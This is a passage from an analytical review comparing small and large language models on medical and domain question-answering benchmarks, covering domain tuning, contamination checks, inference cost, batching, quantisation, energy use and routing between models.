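The twelve models in the main comparison all answered the same 47% of the questions correctly and all missed the same 3.5%, so their scores differ only because of the other half or so. Counting only those questions, the average lead rises from 8.7 points to about 18.

PubMedQA is an exception, with an average lead of only 1.3 points. Each item pairs a question with a research abstract whose conclusion has been removed (*RAmBLA*, 2024), so it tests reading more than memory. Nananukul and Kejriwal's prompt appears to have included the abstract, since Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.8%. That is close to its PubMedQA score in *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* when given passages from the right paper, and well above its score there without them.

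The test can hardly separate models of any size, so the narrow gap doesn't prove that small models read abstracts as well as large ones. All 14 models scored between 74.8% and 81.6%, and GPT-4 had already reached 81.2% in 2023. The twelve main models also missed the same 42 of the 500 questions, some of which depend on whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe".

### Two small models 24 points apart

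On MedQA, Qwen 3.5 9B scored 91.9% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.5%. These models are nearly equal in size, but the 24.4-point difference between them is larger than the gap between any of the smaller models and its larger partner on this set. Qwen 3.5 9B and the 284B DeepSeek model were the only two smaller models that scored above the human-expert score of 87%.

Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 9B 20 months after Llama 3.1 8B came out. The newer model reasons at length before it answers, and it used 17.6 million tokens on the four sets, compared with 5.2 million for Llama. This extra reasoning can't explain the whole difference in scores, because in the test without answer choices, Qwen used only slightly more tokens per question than Llama and still led by 20 points on MedQA.

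An organisation that can run only small models therefore first needs to choose a good one. A published comparison between "8B models" and large ones may be a poor guide to the small model the organisation is considering, especially if the comparison relies on Llama 3.1 8B, as many still do.

### Removing the answer choices

In the test without answer choices, the models wrote their own answers to the three examination sets, and Claude Sonnet 5 compared each answer with the official one. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The larger models' average lead grew from 10.1 to 13.4 percentage points. Among the open models of known size, it grew from about 8.3 to 10.9 points.

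The fall probably overstates how much the models depend on seeing the answer. Some questions are worded "which of the following". Without the list, several answers can be reasonable, but only the official one earns credit. The grading seems sound. An independent veterinarian reviewed 50 of the verdicts, agreed with 49 and called the other borderline.

Whether the gap between smaller and larger models grows when the choices are removed depends on how one measures it. With the choices shown, the smaller models gave about 1.8 times as many wrong answers as the larger ones. Without them, the ratio was only 1.3, because the larger models were often wrong too. Nananukul and Kejriwal likewise found that the widening disappears when they compare odds instead of percentages. The difference in percentage points is more useful for choosing a model, since it gives the number of extra mistakes per 100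 questions, which rose from about 10 to 13.

The Qwen pair also inflates the increase. Qwen 3.5 9B used its reasoning mode when it saw the choices, but without them it used only about a tenth as many tokens per question. Without that pair, the average lead grew by 2.4 points instead of 3.3. A multiple-choice test therefore does make small models look closer to large ones than they are, but probably by only a few points.

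### Whether the models had memorised the questions

These questions are public, so a model may have been trained on them. To test for this, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the four answer choices and asked it to write the question they belonged to. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether that question matched the original. Llama 3.1 8B reconstructed 9.3% of the questions, and Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8%, the highest share of any model tested.

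Accuracy was only modestly lower on questions the models couldn't reconstruct, which suggests that their high scores didn't come mainly from remembered questions. The models averaged 88.4% on the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on the others, which made up 73% to 91% of the total. Even this difference may not come from memory, because easy questions are probably easier both to answer and to reconstruct. When the researchers compared different models on the same question, the models that could reconstruct it were no more likely to answer it correctly.

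Reconstruction also measures memory only loosely. Claude Opus 5.5 rated 120 successful reconstructions in two independent runs. In both runs, it judged that a model could have inferred 107 of them from the answer choices and ordinary textbook knowledge, and it found none that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original.

In a stricter test, each model received the first half of each of 180 questions and had to write the second half. Telling the models which dataset a question came from did not make their completions more accurate on average, and only 14 of the 4,320 completions came close to the original wording.

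Word-for-word memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the high scores, and it does not seem to explain the advantage of larger models either. The larger model in a pair was worse than usual at reconstructing the questions that only it answered correctly. But none of these tests can detect a milder form of contamination, in which a developer trains a model on similar questions from the same examination, as Google openly did with MedGemma.

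### How developers train a model for one field

Developers who want a specialised model usually start from a finished general one. In continued training, they train it further on text from the field, still on its original task of predicting the next token. This can change every parameter.

Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, continued training three existing models on German medical text. To collect the text, they had a language model label about 260,000 web documents as medical or not, then trained a much smaller classifier on those labels. The classifier picked 7.3 million medical documents, containing 5.1 billion words, from 428 million German ones. They trained each model on two passes through this text. Because continued training can weaken a model's ability to follow instructions, they then merged each new model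 with its original by interpolating between their parameters.

Unlike most studies of this kind, this one gave the larger model the same training. Qwen2.5 7B's average score on four German medical tests rose from 59.1 to 65.3, and Mistral Small 24B's rose from 71.9 to 74.9. Training only the 7B model narrowed its gap to the 24B model from 12.9 points to 6.7, while training both narrowed it to 9.7. So about half of the apparent catching up came from leaving the larger model untrained, although standard errors of about 1.5 points make the exact share uncertain.

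Training raised the 7B model's score on 500 translated MedQA examination questions by only four points, to 54.2, far below the untrained 24B model's 68.8. One possible reason is that a model sees a rare fact too few times in two passes over the text to learn it. An 8B model should be large enough to store a profession's facts, but in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models needed hundreds of exposures to store facts efficiently.

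Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and learns a correction to some of them:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

*W* is one of the model's grids of parameters. *B* is a tall, narrow grid with *r* columns and *A* is a short, wide grid with *r* rows, so their product has the same shape as *W*. *r* is the rank, and α sets the strength of the correction. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, changing it directly means adjusting 16.8 million numbers. A correction of rank 64 means adjusting 524,288, about 3% as many. A common variant, QLoRA, also quantises the original parameters during training to save memory.

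After training, the developer can add the correction to *W*, which leaves the model with the same architecture and number of parameters as before.

### MedGemma

MedGemma also keeps the architecture of its general counterpart, Gemma 3, so comparing the two shows what the medical training added. According to Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), the 27B text model was trained partly by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's answers and the probabilities used to generate them. The training questions included 9,275 from MedQA's training portion and 182,806 from MedMCQA's. The larger model also wrote about 200,000 new questions, using existing ones as examples.

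The report includes one set of questions, MedXpertQA, that Google kept out of the training altogether.

| Model | MedQA (%) | MedXpertQA, text questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.7 | 11.6 |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.4 | 14.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.9 | 15.7 |
| MedGemma 27B | 87.7 | 25.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.6 | 43.1 |
| o3 | 93.3 | 54.6 |

The medical training closed about 70% of the gap between Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's o3 on MedQA, but only about 26% on MedXpertQA. The training did help on unfamiliar questions, but MedGemma 27B looks much closer to the best large models when it is tested on the kind of question it trained on. It also used extra computation when answering MedQA, which may account for some of its gain there.

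Newer general models now score far higher than specialised ones on the unfamiliar questions. In the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), MedGemma 27B scored 21.8% on MedXpertQA's text questions, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 78.2%.

*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) independently tested the 4B models, both quantised to 4 bits. On MedQA's 1,273 test questions, Gemma 3 4B scored 46.4% and MedGemma 4B scored 53.3%. The 6.8-point gain is clearly larger than chance would produce, but only half the 13.7 points Google reported. Quantisation and a different prompt may explain the difference.

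Buskila also gave both models passages from a search. This made no significant difference, and Buskila concludes that a specialised model is a more reliable investment than a search system. The experiment is too favourable to MedGemma to support this. The passages were explanations attached to MedMCQA's training questions, which MedGemma had trained on, and they were unlikely to state the best treatment for a particular patient in MedQA. The search system in the public health study by Feldman and colleagues helped so much because its documents contained the answers.

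In Nananukul and Kejriwal's comparison, MedGemma 27B scored 84.7% over all four sets, about a point more than Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which have 15 to 25 times as many parameters. On the three examination sets without the answer choices, MedGemma 27B scored 48.5%, below Maverick at 53.4% and Mistral Large 3 at 57.1%. Removing the choices lowered the two MedGemma models' scores the most, by 37.6 points for the 27B model and 40.0 for the 4B.

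One suggested explanation is that medically trained models rely more on the choices. A more specific explanation is that MedGemma 4B's training may have made it good at two particular multiple-choice examinations, MedQA and MedMCQA. Without the choices, it lost 42 points on MedQA, where the average model lost 29, and 40 on MedMCQA, where the average was 36. On MedBullets, which Google doesn't list as training data, it lost 28 points, exactly the average. The pattern is weaker for the 27B model, which lost somewhat more than average on all three. Both models also wrote very little without the choices, and asking them to reason first might have recovered some of the loss.

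MedGemma 4B's scores need checking before anyone relies on them. Nananukul and Kejriwal report that it scored 85.6% on MedQA, 21 points above Google's figure and 32 above Buskila's. They ran both MedGemma models through a third-party service, which may have used a different version or different settings. The 27B model scored only four points above Google's figure, so the doubt applies mainly to the 4B model.

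Medical training can also make a model worse. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with UltraMedical, a version tuned for medicine. The tuned model did worse on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about medical terms. An organisation should therefore test a specialised model against its general counterpart before adopting it.

### Trials against large general models

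A specialised small model can match a large general one because it knows the field better, or because it has learned what the test's answers look like. *Identifying and Addressing User-level Security Concerns in Smart Homes Using "Smaller" LLMs* (Chowdhury, Anonto and colleagues, 2025) mostly shows the second effect.

In one study, researchers collected 3,319 questions and answers from public forums, trained the 223-million-parameter T5-base on 2,383 of them and tested it on 340. With a background passage for each question, T5-base scored an F1 of 0.52 and GPT-4o scored 0.50. Without the passages, T5-base scored 0.25 and GPT-4o scored 0.40.

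GPT-4o received the same passages but no tuning. This put it at a disadvantage, because F1 rewards wording shared with the reference answers, which another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had condensed to about 40 words each. The tuned model was trained on more than 2,000 answers in this style, while GPT-4o had no examples of the expected length and phrasing. A few sample answers in GPT-4o's prompt might have changed the result.

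Gemini had also drafted each passage from the question and its answer, so the passages probably contained most of what a model needed. This may be why size hardly mattered. The smallest tuned model, with 60 million parameters, scored highest at 0.56. Among the untuned models, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.45 and Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.43. Because a 70B model barely beat a 3B one, this test can't show that a small model has caught up with a large one in general ability. The scores without passages are better evidence of knowledge, and GPT-4o was far ahead on those.

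Platt and Nayak (2025) claim in *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models* that their small ship-tracking model has accuracy similar to that of larger models, but they ran no large model on their test. They used GPT-4o and o3-mini to write 21,543 questions and answers about US ship-position records, then tuned Qwen2.5 7B on them with QLoRA. A typical prompt held about 74,000 tokens of records. An answer counted as correct if every number in it was within 10% of the reference. By this rule, 75 of the 100 answers marked by hand were correct, as were 354 of the 500 marked by a program.

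An accuracy of 75% may be useful, but without scores for GPT-4o and the untuned Qwen model, nobody can tell whether it is close to a large model's accuracy or how much the tuning helped. The same two models also wrote the training and test questions, twelve for each set of records. If questions about the same records appeared in both the training and test sets, the test was easier than real use. The reference answers may also contain errors, since models produced them from hundreds of ship positions at a time.

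Platt and Nayak first tuned Magistral Small 24B, which they say memorised patterns without understanding them. But they give no score for it and credit Qwen's better results partly to its ability to handle long prompts, so the comparison isn't evidence that smaller models learn the task better.

*Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) tested a model tuned on a software company's documentation, and the model answered 80% of the questions correctly. The average similarity between a test question and the nearest training question was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical. Accuracy is likely to be lower for questions with no close match in the training data.

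Other studies also compare a tuned small model with an untuned larger one. In *Suppressing Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs* (2026), an 8B model tuned on river-engineering standards beat a general 20B model, which the paper presents as a case of "specialisation over scale". *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines* (2026) tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5 on about 3,000 dialogues to question patients before an appointment. The tuned 7B and 32B models matched or beat GPT-4.1, which had no such tuning. The 32B model did best, while tuning slightly lowered one of the 72B model's scores, perhaps because 3,000 dialogues were too few for it. A larger model may therefore gain little from a small training set, which would favour smaller models where examples are scarce.

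### Equal documents and equal tuning

Palnikov and Gavrilova (2026) compared Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on the documentation of Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many computers. They gave both models the same search system and tuned both on the same 3,614 questions. Their trial, reported in *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation*, comes closest to a fair comparison, though the larger model has only 8 billion parameters.

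| | Llama 3.2 3B, F1 | Llama 3.1 8B, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.541 | 0.595 |
| After tuning (best version) | 0.597 | 0.617 |

The tuned 3B model matched the untuned 8B one, with a 95% interval for the difference from −0.021 to +0.026. Giving both models the same tuning cut the 8B model's lead by more than half, from 0.054 to 0.020, and a lead of that size is only just distinguishable from chance.

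Some of that convergence probably reflects style. Many of the answers are exact commands, version numbers or field names, and F1 penalises a model that adds an explanation. Tuning teaches models to leave explanations out, which helps most if the model was wordy before. But tuning also raised the share of answers that a grading model judged to be well supported by the passages, by 5 to 8 percentage points, so the models seem to have improved in substance as well. The smaller model was still more prone to incomplete answers, which made up 17 of 50 sampled imperfect answers from the tuned 3B model, compared with 7 of 50 from the tuned 8B model.

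The test questions resembled the training questions here too. GPT-5.4 drafted about 90% of the whole set from the same documentation, although a person checked every pair. Real users may ask vaguer questions, or ones that the documentation answers only indirectly.

However, tuning can teach a skill that carries over to another field. In *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?*, a 3B model tuned with LoRA to answer questions about scientific papers also improved on PubMedQA, which wasn't part of its training, although larger models scored higher. This is a good reason to train small models to read and use passages, even when an organisation has few examples from its own field.

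In an older competition on telecommunications standards, tuning mainly helped a model follow instructions. *ColBERT Retrieval and Ensemble Response Scoring for Language Model Question Answering* (Gichamba, Idris and colleagues, 2024) reports that LoRA, retrieved passages and a glossary of abbreviations raised the accuracy of Phi-2, a 2.7B-parameter model, from 41.5% to 81.9%. The original model had often ignored the required answer format, so part of the gain came from correcting that. Falcon-7B, which received passages and a glossary but no tuning, reached only 57.3%. Newer models follow instructions much better, so they should gain less from this kind of tuning.

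### Training and architecture in these results

The trials of specialised models used continued training, distillation and LoRA, none of which changed the model's architecture. When a tuned 7B or 8B model matches a larger one, the result is therefore evidence about training and does not support claims of "architectural efficiency".

Most of the 24-point gap between Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B probably comes from better training. Qwen 3.5 also has a different architecture, which combines attention with recurrent layers, but new designs added only about two or three points on MMLU in the controlled experiments on 8B models. Alibaba also used different data and later tuning, and added a reasoning mode.

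## What models of different sizes cost to run

A small model needs less memory than a large one, but its answers don't always cost less. Cost also depends on how many parameters the model uses for each token, how much it writes before it answers, and how busy the hardware is. In one set of recorded prices, correct answers from a model with 284B parameters cost less than a third as much as those from a 9B model. Small models have a clearer advantage when an organisation must run the model on its own machines, because memory then limits which models it can run.

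### Computation and memory for one question

For each token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. A question therefore takes about

$$F = 2\,N_{\text{act}}\,(T_{\text{in}} + T_{\text{out}})$$

operations, where *T*<sub>in</sub> and *T*<sub>out</sub> are the numbers of tokens in the prompt and the answer. Training takes about three times as many per token, because the computer must also work out how to adjust each parameter. Memory depends on the total parameter count:

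$$M = b\,N_{\text{total}} + k\,(T_{\text{in}} + T_{\text{out}})$$

Here *b* is the number of bytes per parameter (2 at 16 bits, 0.5 at 4 bits), and *k* is the number of bytes that the attention layers store for each token of context. If several people use the model at once, each adds their own stored context.

Suppose a system puts 4,000 tokens of instructions and passages in the prompt and the model writes a 300-token answer.

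| Model | Operations (trillions) | Parameters at 16 bits (GB) | Parameters at 4 bits (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, dense | 69 | 16 | 4 |
| 31B, dense | 267 | 62 | 16 |
| 35B, 3B active | 26 | 70 | 18 |
| 117B, 5.1B active | 44 | 234 | 59 |

The 117B model does about a third less arithmetic than the 8B model but needs about fifteen times the memory. It has the same dimensions as gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI distributes at just over 4 bits per parameter, so in practice it needs closer to four times the memory of an 8B model at 16 bits. The 35B model does a tenth of the arithmetic of the 31B model but needs slightly more memory.

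The stored context for a question of this length takes up little memory. For each token, each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers stores eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers each. That is 65,536 numbers per token, or 131 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, so 4,300 tokens take up 0.56 GB.

### Batching and idle hardware

A model can process all the tokens of a prompt together, but it writes its answer one token at a time. For each token it writes, the processor must fetch all the active parameters from memory. A graphics processor that in practice does 400 trillion operations and fetches 3 trillion bytes a second, running the 8B model at 16 bits, would read the 4,000-token prompt in about 0.16 seconds and then need about 1.6 seconds to write 300 tokens. The prompt accounts for 93% of the arithmetic but less than a tenth of the time.

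Most of the processor's capacity for arithmetic goes unused while the model generates text, so operators answer many questions together, a technique called batching. Each time the processor fetches the model's parameters, it produces the next token of every answer in the batch. It must also fetch each question's stored context, so a step with 20 questions takes about 1.65 times as long as a step with one. Because the longer step produces 20 tokens instead of one, generating each answer costs about one-twelfth as much.

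Small batches help mixture-of-experts models less than they help dense models. For one answer, Mixtral 8x7B uses only two of its eight experts at each layer to generate the next token. For a batch of ten answers, it uses about 94% of the experts if they are selected independently for each answer, so the processor must fetch nearly the whole model. The model still does less arithmetic per token, but this makes a big difference only when batches are large enough for arithmetic to limit speed.

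The cost per query depends partly on how busy the hardware is. A company that sells access to a model can fill its batches with requests from thousands of customers, while a hospital's own machine may stand idle all night. In *Large Databases Need Small, Open-Weight Language Models* (Glenn, 2026), running a benchmark of database queries cost $226.64 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at list prices and $0.58 with Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory. Part of this 390-fold saving came from Glenn's software, which avoids unnecessary calls to the model. The $0.58 also covers only about three hours' rental of the card at $0.18 an hour. An organisation that kept the card available all month would pay about $131, however few queries it ran.

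### Long prompts

In many systems, input tokens cost more in total than output tokens. Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, cites data from the cost-tracking company Vantage in which input tokens account for about 85% of the cost of a typical agent session. An agent works in many steps, and at each one it resends the model its instructions and the conversation so far, along with the latest results. Costs are split similarly in a question-answering system that gives the model dozens of passages.

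Long prompts also require arithmetic that the formula for *F* leaves out, because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, these comparisons add about 7% to the arithmetic for a 4,000-token prompt but more than double it for a 70,000-token one. The stored context for 70,000 tokens takes up 9.2 GB of memory, more than half as much as the parameters, and five prompts of that length at once would need 46 GB for their contexts alone.

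Hybrid models such as Qwen3.5 avoid most of this extra storage and arithmetic, which can make them much cheaper to run on long documents even if the design adds little or nothing to accuracy. Supplying fewer passages also saves money, and in the public health test by Feldman and colleagues, most models did best with three or five passages.

### What a thousand correct answers cost

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal recorded what they paid for each model. The table shows these costs for seven of the models on the 3,076 medical multiple-choice questions.

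| Model | Total (active) parameters | Tokens (millions) | Charge | Charge per 1,000 correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | 5.2 | $0.16 | $0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21B (3.6B) | 5.8 | $0.48 | $0.20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284B (13B) | 6.0 | $0.84 | $0.32 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 9B | 17.6 | $2.78 | $1.09 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,600B (49B) | 5.8 | $7.60 | $2.85 |
| MedGemma 4B | 4B | 5.6 | $7.84 | $3.26 |
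| GPT-5.6 Luna | undisclosed | 5.0 | $8.89 | $3.29 |

Qwen 3.5 9B cost more than three times as much per correct answer as DeepSeek V4 Flash, a 284B model, mainly because its long reasoning used nearly three times as many tokens. By the formula above, Qwen also did about twice as much computation, with about 317 quadrillion operations compared with DeepSeek's 156 quadrillion.

When the researchers removed the answer choices, Qwen hardly reasoned and became cheaper than DeepSeek. A thousand correct answers cost $0.14 with Qwen and $0.43 with DeepSeek. Anyone comparing the costs of two models therefore needs to run them with the reasoning settings they intend to use.

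These charges are list prices, which can differ greatly from the cost of computing. A provider's price also has to cover idle capacity and profit, and competition may push it down for popular models. MedGemma 4B is the smallest model in the table, but it cost about 45 times as much per token as Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used MedGemma through a small specialist service and Llama through a marketplace of competing providers. A hospital that ran both models on its own hardware would probably pay less to run MedGemma.

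### Speed on an organisation's own hardware

*Cloud and On-Premises Deployment of Uzbek Legal RAG via Targeted Retriever Fine-Tuning* (Danielyan, Avetisyan and Davtyan, 2026) describes a commercial system that answers questions about Uzbekistan's laws. Its developers would have chosen the wrong model if they had relied on list prices. Some clients can't let their documents leave their own machines, so the developers needed an open model that would run quickly on limited hardware. Speed was hard to achieve because the system supplies the model with 50 passages, totalling 55,000 to 90,000 tokens.

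The developers tested models on 504 questions with reference answers that legal experts had written or approved, and another model graded the results. With the search model they had trained for these clients, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.724 and Qwen3.6 35B, which has 3B active parameters, scored 0.671. The developers chose Qwen because it was faster. The table gives median timings on an H200, a high-end graphics processor for data centres.

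| | Qwen3.6 35B (3B active) | Gemma 4 31B (dense) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 2.4 s | 14.7 s |
| Time for the whole response | 29.7 s | 63.9 s |
| Writing speed, tokens per second | 171 | 18 |
| Tokens written | 4,944 | 736 |

Qwen generated tokens 9.5 times as fast, close to the tenfold difference in active parameters. But it generated nearly seven times as many tokens, many of them for reasoning, so it finished only about twice as fast.

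Through hosted services, the same 504 questions cost $8.48 with Qwen and $4.36 with Gemma. Danielyan and colleagues argue that these prices reflect the economics of cloud providers, and that on a client's own server the cost depends mainly on how many questions the hardware can handle. A rough calculation supports them. The cloud version of the assistant receives about 30,000 questions a month, or one every 21 seconds if they all arrive during 176 working hours. Assuming the timings come from questions handled one at a time, Gemma would spend about 70% of those hours just reading prompts, compared with about 11% for Qwen. With Gemma, queues would form whenever several people asked at once.

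It is less clear whether the speed was worth the lost quality. The two models differed widely in how well they avoided inventing things, with Gemma scoring 0.879 and Qwen 0.710, though Qwen's answers were slightly more complete (0.563 to 0.534). In a legal assistant, an invented rule can do more harm than a missing detail, so the lost quality may matter more than the overall averages suggest. These scores are only approximate, since the grader's ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with those of experts on the 52 questions that both scored.

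The search model mattered at least as much as the choice between the two readers. Gemma's score rose from 0.724 to 0.803 with Google's closed embedding model, which these clients couldn't use. The developers had already narrowed the gap by training an open embedding model, which raised the share of questions with a correct passage in the top five from 87.6% to 91.6%. They also tried to tune a reader but gave up, because each experiment had to process very long prompts and the law would soon change anyway.

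Danielyan and colleagues use Gemini 3 Flash in the cloud version, where clients' documents can leave their machines. It scored 0.850 for $21.72, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.839 for $142.63. At 30,000 questions a month, Gemini would cost about $1,300 and Claude about $8,500. Neither company publishes its model's size, but the result shows that a more expensive model isn't always better at a given task.

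### Ordinary processors

Many offices have no graphics processor suitable for language models. Baturova, Bruches and colleagues ran 17 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors, within 16 GB of memory (*Little Brains, Big Feats*, 2026). Each model answered 500 questions in Russian with the reference documents supplied, and a panel of three models graded the answers from 0 to 1. The times are averages over 50 questions.

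| Model | Correctness | Faithfulness to the documents | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.54 | 0.72 | 32 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.58 | 0.74 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.77 | 67 |
| Qwen3 4B, original version | 0.69 | 0.81 | 205 |
| Qwen3 4B, July 2025 version | 0.71 | 0.80 | 71 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.83 | 339 |
| GPT-5 mini (hosted) | 0.73 | 0.89 | not reported |

The researchers put the newer 4B model into production. It scored almost the same as the 8B model and answered nearly five times as fast. Size explains only part of that difference, since the original 4B model was about 1.7 times as fast as the 8B model. The newer 4B model was almost three times as fast as the original 4B, probably because it doesn't write out its reasoning, which the original Qwen3 models do by default.

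Baturova and colleagues conclude that some small models surpassed large ones, but their results don't support this. The only larger model they appear to have tested was GPT-5 mini, whose size is undisclosed, and it scored highest on both correctness and faithfulness. The graders may also have missed subtle errors, because the researchers had checked them on answers taken from unrelated questions, which are very easy to reject. Two of the three graders, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3 8B, were also among the models tested, and they may have favoured their own answers.

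A 4B model on an ordinary computer did nearly as well as a commercial model on questions whose answers were in the documents. It took 71 seconds per answer, so one machine could handle about 50 questions an hour. That may be enough for a small office if people can accept the wait.

### Energy and quantisation

Smits and Walkowiak (2026), in *Evaluating Cost-Efficiency of LLMs in a RAG Setup on Polish Wikipedia*, measured energy use as well as quality. For each of 1,000 questions in Polish, they gave every model the same ten Wikipedia passages. GPT-4o compared the models' answers in pairs, and the researchers converted its verdicts into a rating π for each model, such that

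$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

They then sent 100 questions to each model, one at a time, and recorded the power that the server drew.

| Model | Rating | Memory (GB) | Energy per question (kJ) | Average answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLLuM 70B | 1.292 | 131 | 21.6 | 255 |
| PLLuM 70B, 8 bits | 1.207 | 70 | 63.1 | 223 |
| PLLuM 70B, 4 bits | 0.734 | 41 | 43.1 | 83 |
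| PLLuM 12B | 1.273 | 23 | 3.5 | 235 |
| Bielik 11B | 1.061 | 21 | 10.2 | 670 |
| Bielik 4.6B | 0.800 | 9 | 4.2 | 386 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.632 | 9 | 4.3 | 173 |

The 12B PLLuM model was rated almost as highly as the 70B one and used a sixth of the energy. The ratings imply that the 70B model would win about 50.4% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. Smits and Walkowiak describe the 12B model as keeping 98.5% of the quality, but that figure is the ratio of the two ratings, which isn't a percentage of quality. The result agrees with the other tests in which a passage states the answer. The models differ in more than size, since the 70B one is based on Llama and the 12B one on a Mistral model.

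Bielik 11B used nearly three times as much energy per question as PLLuM 12B because its answers were nearly three times as long. The two models used almost the same energy per token. Gemma 3 4B used more energy than the 12B model despite writing less, which the researchers attribute to server software that was poorly suited to Gemma.

Storing the 70B model at 8 bits instead of 16 halved the memory it needed but tripled its energy use, probably because the software converted the parameters back to 16 bits as it ran. Other software or another method of quantisation might well save energy. The loss of quality at 4 bits may also be specific to the method. In this test, though, the 12B model at 16 bits clearly outperformed the 70B model at 4 bits and used little more than half as much memory.

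At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, electricity for 1,000 questions would cost only about $1.20 with the 70B model and $0.20 with the 12B model, and batching would reduce both figures. Hardware affects the cost more, because the unquantised 70B model needed two H100 graphics processors and the 12B model needed only one.

Quantisation can also reduce accuracy in ways that an automatic grader misses. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for questions about postponing university exams, built with Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits. It took just under a minute per question. Human raters scored its answers 1.24 out of 2 for correctness on average, and scored those from the same model at full precision on a hosted service 1.43. GPT-5.4's scores for the two set-ups were almost the same (1.44 and 1.48). The set-ups also differed in hosting and some of their software, so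 quantisation may not be the only cause. But an organisation that plans to run a quantised model should test that version and have people check some of the answers.

### Savings from a smaller search model

Ning and colleagues estimated that searching takes very little computation compared with writing an answer, so a smaller search model usually saves little. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) still argue for using one in *Smarter, not Bigger*. They worked with Volvo Cars to develop HIL-GPT, an assistant that helps engineers find requirements and test cases for hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which a car's real control units run in a simulated environment. They tuned three search models on examples from the company's records and tested them on 2,172 queries.

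| Search model | Parameters | Right result first, before tuning | Right result first, after tuning | Cost of tuning | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-base | 110M | 50.7% | 60.7% | $50 | 15 ms |
| gtr-t5-large | 335M | 58.2% | 58.4% | $150 | 45 ms |
| gtr-t5-xl | 1,241M | 57.3% | 63.3% | $600 | 120 ms |

Cost is a weak reason to reject the largest model here, although Feng and colleagues prefer the smallest for its balance of accuracy, speed and cost. Only the middle model gained less than two points from tuning, though they report this of both larger models. The largest gained six points and finished first. Tuning it cost a one-time $550 more, and it added about a tenth of a second to each search, which users would not notice because the assistant took 17.4 seconds on average to respond. Its 2.6-point lead over the smallest model could partly be due to chance, and may matter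 less in practice because the assistant passes on the top five results.

Ten engineers also compared HIL-GPT with GPT-4o mini working without documents. They preferred HIL-GPT in nine of ten sessions, although it took an average of 17.4 seconds to respond, compared with 2.4 seconds for GPT-4o mini. This is reasonable evidence that engineers will wait for answers based on their company's own records. It doesn't show that small models can match larger ones, because nobody tested a larger model with the same documents.

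### Sending only the hard questions to a large model

An organisation doesn't have to use one model for everything. It can give each question to a small model first and pass it on to a large one only if the small model seems to have failed. If the small model costs *c*<sub>s</sub> per question, the large one costs *c*<sub>l</sub>, and a share *e* of questions goes on to the large model, the average cost is

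$$c = c_s + e\,c_l$$

This is cheaper than using the large model for every question as long as *e* is below 1 − *c*<sub>s</sub>/*c*<sub>l</sub>. If the small model costs a tenth as much, sending almost 90% of questions on to the large model still saves money.

It is difficult to know which questions to pass on to the large model. Suppose the small model answers 80% of questions correctly, and an automatic check catches 70% of its mistakes but also flags 10% of its correct answers. The system passes on 22% of questions, and 6% of its answers are mistakes that the check missed, however good the large model is. A reliable check can be hard to find. In tests by Abdallah and colleagues, for example, the scores of search models hardly predicted whether a search had found a relevant passage.

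On the medical examinations, Llama 3.1 8B, the cheapest model, answered 65% of the questions correctly. A perfect router, which would send only the other 35% to GPT-5.6 Luna, would be at least as accurate as Luna alone and would cost about $1.06 per 1,000 questions instead of $2.89. But DeepSeek V4 Flash by itself cost $0.27 per 1,000 questions and came within about a percentage point of Luna's accuracy. Finding a good inexpensive model may therefore save more than routing between a weak model and an expensive one.

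In *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, Nambiar (2026) measured costs and success rates on a banking benchmark. Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model's weaknesses and, in one configuration, also sent difficult situations to a larger model. Better instructions may account for much or all of the saving, so the 7% in the title is weak evidence that sending difficult situations to a larger model cuts costs. The costs leave out the developer's time. The method also needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones, and many legal and medical questions have no quick check of this kind.

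Choosing a model by the type of work avoids the need to judge each answer. Mane divides agent tasks among three tiers of models and keeps the most capable for steps that require judgment. A law firm could similarly use a small model to find a clause and a large one to answer questions about how the clause applies. The Thai court cases suggest that this division would be sensible.

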